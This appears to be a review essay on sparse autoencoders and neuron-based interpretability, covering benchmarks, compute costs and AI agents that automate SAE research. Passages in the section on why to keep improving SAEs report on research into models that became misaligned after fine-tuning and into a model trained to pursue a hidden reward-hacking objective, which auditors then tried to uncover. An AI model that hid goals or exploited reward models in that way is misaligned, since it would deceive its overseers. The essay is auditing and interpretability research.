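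In the essay, Cammarata objects that SAEs are unnecessary. An SAE is a second model that approximates what the original model would look like with superposition undone. Cammarata accepts that there may be no alternative if networks really are tangled, but argues that they are not and that researchers should study the original model.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They tested three claims:

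| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Few neurons matter at once | Set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts to zero | The model's loss rose by 2.9% |
| Each neuron has few jobs | Group its activations by the neurons that drive it and those that use its output | Most neurons had one job, or one that mattered far more than the rest |
| Short descriptions predict activity | Ask another model whether the neuron activates in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |

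In a harder version of the last test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the neuron with this simulation repaired 73% of the damage from removing it, as a share of the most the researchers could have repaired. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

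The remaining 7.8% of neurons is still a lot to read. In a layer with 5,000 neurons, it would be 390 active neurons per token, compared with the 20 to 200 active latents usual for SAEs, and a reader would need to go through them at every layer. The descriptions also apply best to strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% for each neuron. Random text is also an easy comparison, because a description such as "Colorado" would separate texts about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron also responded to Utah.

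Still, people have accepted SAE latents on similar evidence. Researchers have also traced circuits, the chains of units that produce a particular output, and found that circuits made of neurons were as sparse and faithful as those made of SAE latents.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, supports part of Goodfire's case. It examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the token "John" in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

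Other researchers at Anthropic still call neurons polysemantic. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) write in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. This is compatible with the 1% figure, since a neuron could serve one feature in one text and another in a different text.

Turner and colleagues also describe a problem that would remain even with a perfect dictionary. To understand a computation, researchers want to know how strongly each feature affects later ones, which they can calculate from the model's weights. But all the features pass through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features. As a result, two features that never occur together can have a strong calculated connection that plays no useful part in the model. Better latents would not remove these connections, so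 researchers need another way to identify them.

Goodfire's tests, like most tests of SAEs, are also limited because they use ordinary text. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in unexpected situations. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour in such situations.

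### Why keep improving SAEs?

Anthropic has also moved away from decomposing models into parts as its main goal. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that its interpretability team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can reason more without writing it down, so reading their output is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Another is a growing need to investigate why models have misbehaved, for instance in recent cybersecurity incidents.

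These reasons concern urgency and would apply even if SAEs worked well. Unlike DeepMind's negative results, they are not evidence that SAEs fail, and they don't support Goodfire's argument that SAEs are unnecessary. Anthropic has also continued to publish work on SAEs. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) included an early report on a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE, and called SAEs a valuable tool.

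The best argument for improving SAEs is that they provide a list of candidate concepts without needing a hypothesis, so they can reveal something nobody thought to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, and a steering prompt has to name the behaviour. The 2025 comparisons on probing and steering all began with a known concept, so they tested SAEs where this strength matters least.

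SAEs can help researchers investigate misbehaving models. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI studied models that became broadly misaligned after a narrow fine-tuning. The researchers compared SAE activations before and after the fine-tuning and selected the latents that had changed most, so they did not have to guess in advance what the fine-tuning had changed.

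Anthropic tested a similar use in a blind exercise in 2025. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the reward models that grade answers during training. Four other teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, and the one that failed could only chat with the model through the ordinary interface. In a later comparison of eight techniques, analysing SAE latents and searching the training data were the most effective. But the researchers who ran the comparison already knew the answer, and the way the model had learned its objective probably made that objective easier to find than a real one.

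SAEs now have competitors for this task as well. Anthropic reports that natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, helped AI agents find the cause of the same model's misalignment without access to the training data. Neurons may also be enough, since *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that they steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. As detectors of harmful text, neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

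An SAE has one practical advantage over neurons. Researchers can train it on the residual stream, where it gives a single list of what the model represents at that point, including contributions from attention layers. MLP neurons show only what their own layers add. Researchers could test whether this advantage justifies training a dictionary by giving auditors the same models with hidden behaviours and comparing how many of the behaviours they find using SAEs, neurons and natural language autoencoders. The SAEs should have a suitable L0 and a design that limits absorption, because most of the published comparisons used SAEs that may have had neither.

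## Does progress depend more on ideas or on compute, and is it the same for language models?

SAE research has relied more on ideas than language-model research has, because new SAE designs are cheap to try, while much of the measured progress in language-model algorithms appears only in large training runs. Training six SAEs can cost about a dollar, although showing that one design learns better latents than another can cost more than a thousand. The main obstacle for SAEs may now be a shortage of scores that can distinguish a small improvement from none.

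### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by the compute it saves. If a new training method reaches the same performance as an old one with a tenth of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. The methods can differ, for example, in architecture or in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data.

The research institute Epoch AI published the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Using data on hundreds of models, its researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, for a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Their main statistical model assumed that new algorithms do not change how steeply performance improves with scale, because the researchers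 found little sign of such changes in the data.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that small experiments can't account for a gain of that size. They took a small Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and removed its later improvements one at a time. Most had increased efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. The total stayed below 100 even when the team added other researchers' estimates for innovations it had not tested.

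Scale seems to explain much of the difference. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the gain from early Transformers is a factor of 352. Training models on more data relative to their size adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of a total gain of 3,360 times. However, the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude.

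*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme version of this dependence with a formula:

capability = min(A, T) · T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until T also grows. In that case, AI systems that automated research would soon have to wait for more compute. The same paper offers another explanation for the pattern that Gundlach and colleagues found. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scales because compute was growing, and if it stopped growing, they might look for different ones.

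Better data accounts for another large part of the gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with every combination of seven model recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest dataset cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these would give a factor of 44, but judging by the yearly rate they report, the two together saved only about 15. Patel and Han think data may matter less for larger models, and that many architectural changes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

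Other estimates cover more than pre-training. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* compares finished models released between 2023 and 2025, so it includes the effects of later training stages. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI published a newer estimate of falling prices.

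| Source | What fell | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training compute for a given performance | About 3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, rebuilt from experiments | About 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Pre-training compute for a given benchmark score, in small models | 1.57× |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | All training compute for a given benchmark score | 16× to 60× |
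| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given benchmark score | 5× to 10× |
| Epoch AI | Price of AI | 13× |

The price figures reflect cheaper hardware and competition between sellers as well as better algorithms. *The Price of Progress* looked only at open models to limit the effect of competition, and after it divided out the fall in hardware prices, about 3× a year remained. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this figure matches the estimates for training only by coincidence, because it measures the cost of running models and mostly reflects distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

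The estimate of 16× to 60× is also sensitive to the capability level, with yearly falls ranging from 2× to about 30,000×. Epoch AI's review gives a guess of about 10× a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×.

### What carries over to SAEs

The width-equivalent gain is closely related to the compute-equivalent gain. With the number of tokens fixed, TopK's width-equivalent gain of about nine over ReLU on Gemma-2-2B is also a roughly ninefold reduction in training compute.

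For both language models and sparse autoencoders, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with increasing compute. Compared with LSTMs, the series appears to gain 63% in efficiency each year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, it is always twice as efficient, so it shows no progress. Similarly, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK all look like large advances over ReLU, but on Gemma, JumpReLU and BatchTopK improve on TopK by less than doubling its width would.

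Scale matters in both fields too, since TopK's advantage over ReLU seems to grow as SAEs get wider. But SAEs have no equivalent of the language model's loss. A language model that predicts the same text better is usually better at other tasks too, whereas an SAE can reduce its error by learning worse latents. Loss isn't a perfect measure even for language models. Patel and Han could not compare it between models trained on different datasets, so they used the average score on ten sets of fairly easy questions. For SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had not agreed on any reliable measure of quality. We can calculate how much compute a design saves in reaching a given error, but not in reaching a given level of understanding.

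### The case for ideas

The four thresholded designs appeared within nine months of 2024, and they improved greatly on ReLU without much larger training runs.

A basic experiment to test such ideas costs about one dollar, according to one of SAEBench's authors. That covers training six SAEs, each with 16,000 latents and a different sparsity, on Gemma-2-2B's activations for 200 million tokens, as well as producing those activations. Training the six SAEs takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, and running the first half of the language model to produce the activations takes nearly as many. The total is about a tenth of the compute for one of the largest runs by Patel and Han, who call their study extremely small.

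A researcher with a modest budget can therefore try hundreds of SAE designs. The SAEBench author thought that experiments of this size could validate ideas such as BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

### The case for compute

Small experiments may miss the best ideas. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a change whose benefits grow with scale can look unimportant in a small test, and that some changes might even reduce performance there. Matryoshka SAEs may be an example, since their advantages might not appear at widths well below 65,000 latents.

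For a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, this is still a small expense. Widening the six SAEs to 65,000 latents and training them on 500 million tokens would take about seven times as much compute, or perhaps seven dollars at the same rate. The expense is higher for larger language models, because they need wider SAEs to reach the same error and their activations take more compute to produce.

Compute matters most when researchers want to cover a whole model. The original Gemma Scope has about 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents in total, and over 2,000 SAEs if versions with different sparsity are counted separately. According to Google DeepMind (2024), producing the release took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. That is about 60,000 times the compute used in the one-dollar experiment.

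The activations took up about 20 pebibytes of disk space. A single site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B needed about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens. Even so, Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than producing them again. Replaying a small buffer, as Koriagin and colleagues did later, might avoid much of this storage.

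Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data for it, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and training over a trillion parameters.

Some models in the suite span several layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the decoder needs a separate matrix for each pair of layers. The number of parameters therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, as does the compute in a simple implementation. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained these transcoders only for the two smallest models.

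They also used ideas to save compute. With software that skips zeros, compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They started the multi-layer models from latents copied from SAEs they had already trained on single layers, rather than from random values. Whenever they copied a latent, they marked the most similar latents in later layers to avoid copying the same concept twice.

Gemma Scope 2, the largest public suite of SAEs, depends on design as well as compute, since its single-layer SAEs combine a JumpReLU encoder with a version of the Matryoshka loss. The suite's widest SAEs have a million latents, but *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends those with 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 to most people who want to find features linked to a model's behaviour.

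### Can AI agents find better designs?

AI agents are well suited to experiments that take little compute and produce a numerical score, because they can try one change after another without supervision. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes giving this kind of work to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic.

The agent worked on artificial activations, for which the correct features are known. They came from the benchmark in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which has 16,384 features. Many of these features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can occur only when a more general one does. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because an SAE for a real language model probably also has fewer latents than the model has features.

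The main target was the F1 score, which compares each latent's activity with that of its best-matching feature. A score of 1 means that every latent activates exactly when its feature does. The best existing design, Matryoshka, scored 0.88, while a classifier trained on the correct answers scored 0.97.

In each round, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and wrote a report. One training run took about 20 minutes on a single GPU. The score reached 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher. The average similarity between the latents' directions and the true ones rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The final design made five changes:

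- Training begins with more active latents than the target and gradually reduces the number.
- Each inner Matryoshka dictionary learns from its own error and the error of the full dictionary, but not from the errors in between.
- The SAE regularly sorts its latents by how often they activate, so that the most common ones belong to the smallest dictionary.
- Activations that the SAE reconstructs badly get slightly more weight in the loss.
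- The encoder corrects its first attempt. It reconstructs the activation, encodes the remaining error, and adds 0.3 times the result to its original measurements.

The first two ideas were already in the researcher's code. Claude found the last two by searching the literature, and adapted the encoder from a 2010 paper that the researcher did not know. Another researcher reported in the comments that a team of Claude agents had reached 0.989 with a different method, which switches off active latents that contribute little to the reconstruction.

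Neither result shows that the new designs work on language models. The correcting encoder seemed to fail on language models at the strength that worked best on artificial data, and at lower strengths the researcher could not separate its effect from noise. Properly testing a single change on SAEBench requires several random seeds and several values of L0, which the researcher estimates can easily cost over $1,000. Training five sets of six SAEs for each of two designs would cost about $70 at the rate calculated above, so much of the $1,000 presumably goes to scoring the SAEs or to longer training.

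Some of the improvement may also be specific to the one artificial dataset Claude tested its ideas on. The researcher suspects this and plans to create a set of artificial models with different properties. A commenter added that agents can test so many ideas that some will score well by luck, and recommended checking the best-scoring ideas on data that the search never used.

The choice of score also determines whether a search goes in the right direction. When the encoder corrected itself more than a few times, the SAE explained more variance but matched the true features less well. An agent told to maximise explained variance would have kept adding corrections. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same problem with Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit the remaining error. These SAEs lowered their error by using the interference between overlapping features, without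 learning the features.

Even when the true features are known, a ranking of designs can depend on how researchers train them. *SynthSAEBench* found Matryoshka to be the best design, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found it the worst of four on the same benchmark. With k = 100, the average similarity to the true features was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. Different training settings are the most likely explanation for the disagreement. *Sanity Checks* also recommends training baselines whose encoder or decoder is frozen at or near its starting values. If a new design scores no better than these baselines, its score is not evidence that it learns meaningful features. An automated search could easily include this check.

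Agents also sometimes misinterpret their results. In one round, Claude concluded that an idea didn't work, when a bug had kept its experiment from testing anything. Claude also tended to keep refining its first successes instead of trying something different.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness when ten agents used an existing SAE. For each of 20 concepts, an agent wrote test passages and searched 131,072 latents for the best match. The top agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for latents chosen by experts. Agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding latents that respond only to the right texts (92.9 against 98.9), but much worse at finding ones that steer the model towards the concept (31.5 against 57.8). The agents often designed sensible comparisons and then misread the measurements. The steering gap may be somewhat exaggerated,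 because some expert latents came from a public list of latents already known to work for steering.

### Is measurement the bottleneck?

If researchers can't tell which of two SAEs is better, more ideas and more compute will both be of limited use. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined how serious this problem is for SAEBench. One test scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. Any variation must then come from the scoring, and its size determines how far apart two single scores have to be before the difference is reliable:

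| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing with 5 datasets, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last score has a standard deviation of 0.021, which makes it almost useless for a single comparison and even more misleading in a large search. If an agent tried 100 equally good designs, the best would on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.147 compared with a mean of 0.094, which would look like an improvement of more than 50%.

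When researchers deleted 500 latents, two of the scores, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, got worse as an SAE trained, as though an untrained SAE were better. With 10 latents, the usual setting, spurious correlation removal still declined for two of the four SAEs tested. It was also negatively correlated with true quality on artificial data when researchers deleted many latents. Chanin advises against using either score to evaluate SAEs. This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka, because two of its five leads in SAEBench were on these tests. The audit did not cover absorption, where Matryoshka's lead was largest.

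Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested dictionaries, using three random seeds for each. The variants differed by more than chance would explain on only seven of 34 scores. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which can be measured most precisely but is an unreliable guide to the quality of the latents. On several of the other scores, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who trained each variant once would have chosen among them largely by luck.

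Labelling latents may face a similar limit. In *Automating interpretability with agents 2*, an agent's descriptions of latents scored 82%, about the same as a standard automated tool's 84%, while human experts' descriptions scored 58%. Either the experts understood the latents less well than the automated methods did, or the score depends on something other than understanding. The project's researchers suggest that the latents may also be too flawed for any description to score much higher.

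Researchers can recognize large improvements without precise scores. Matryoshka's reduction in absorption was obvious, as was TopK's lower error than ReLU's. In Chanin's audit, the scores correlated moderately across SAEs that differed greatly in design or sparsity (0.44 on average), but hardly at all across the similar Matryoshka variants (0.08). Experiments that use little compute could therefore reveal any undiscovered designs as valuable as TopK or Matryoshka, even with today's scores, but researchers will need better scores to recognize small refinements.

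Better metrics would also take both ideas and compute. The most reliable one in the audit, sparse probing with 113 datasets, differs from the older version mainly in using many more datasets and tuning its classifiers more carefully. Averaging repeated evaluations also reduces noise, but slowly. To detect a difference of 0.02 in targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents, a researcher would have to score each SAE about 17 times. Repetition can't correct a metric that falls as the SAE improves, and checking for that fault requires SAEs whose true quality is known. For now, these exist only for artificial data, which can't be used to test automated interpretability or RAVEL, because automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model.
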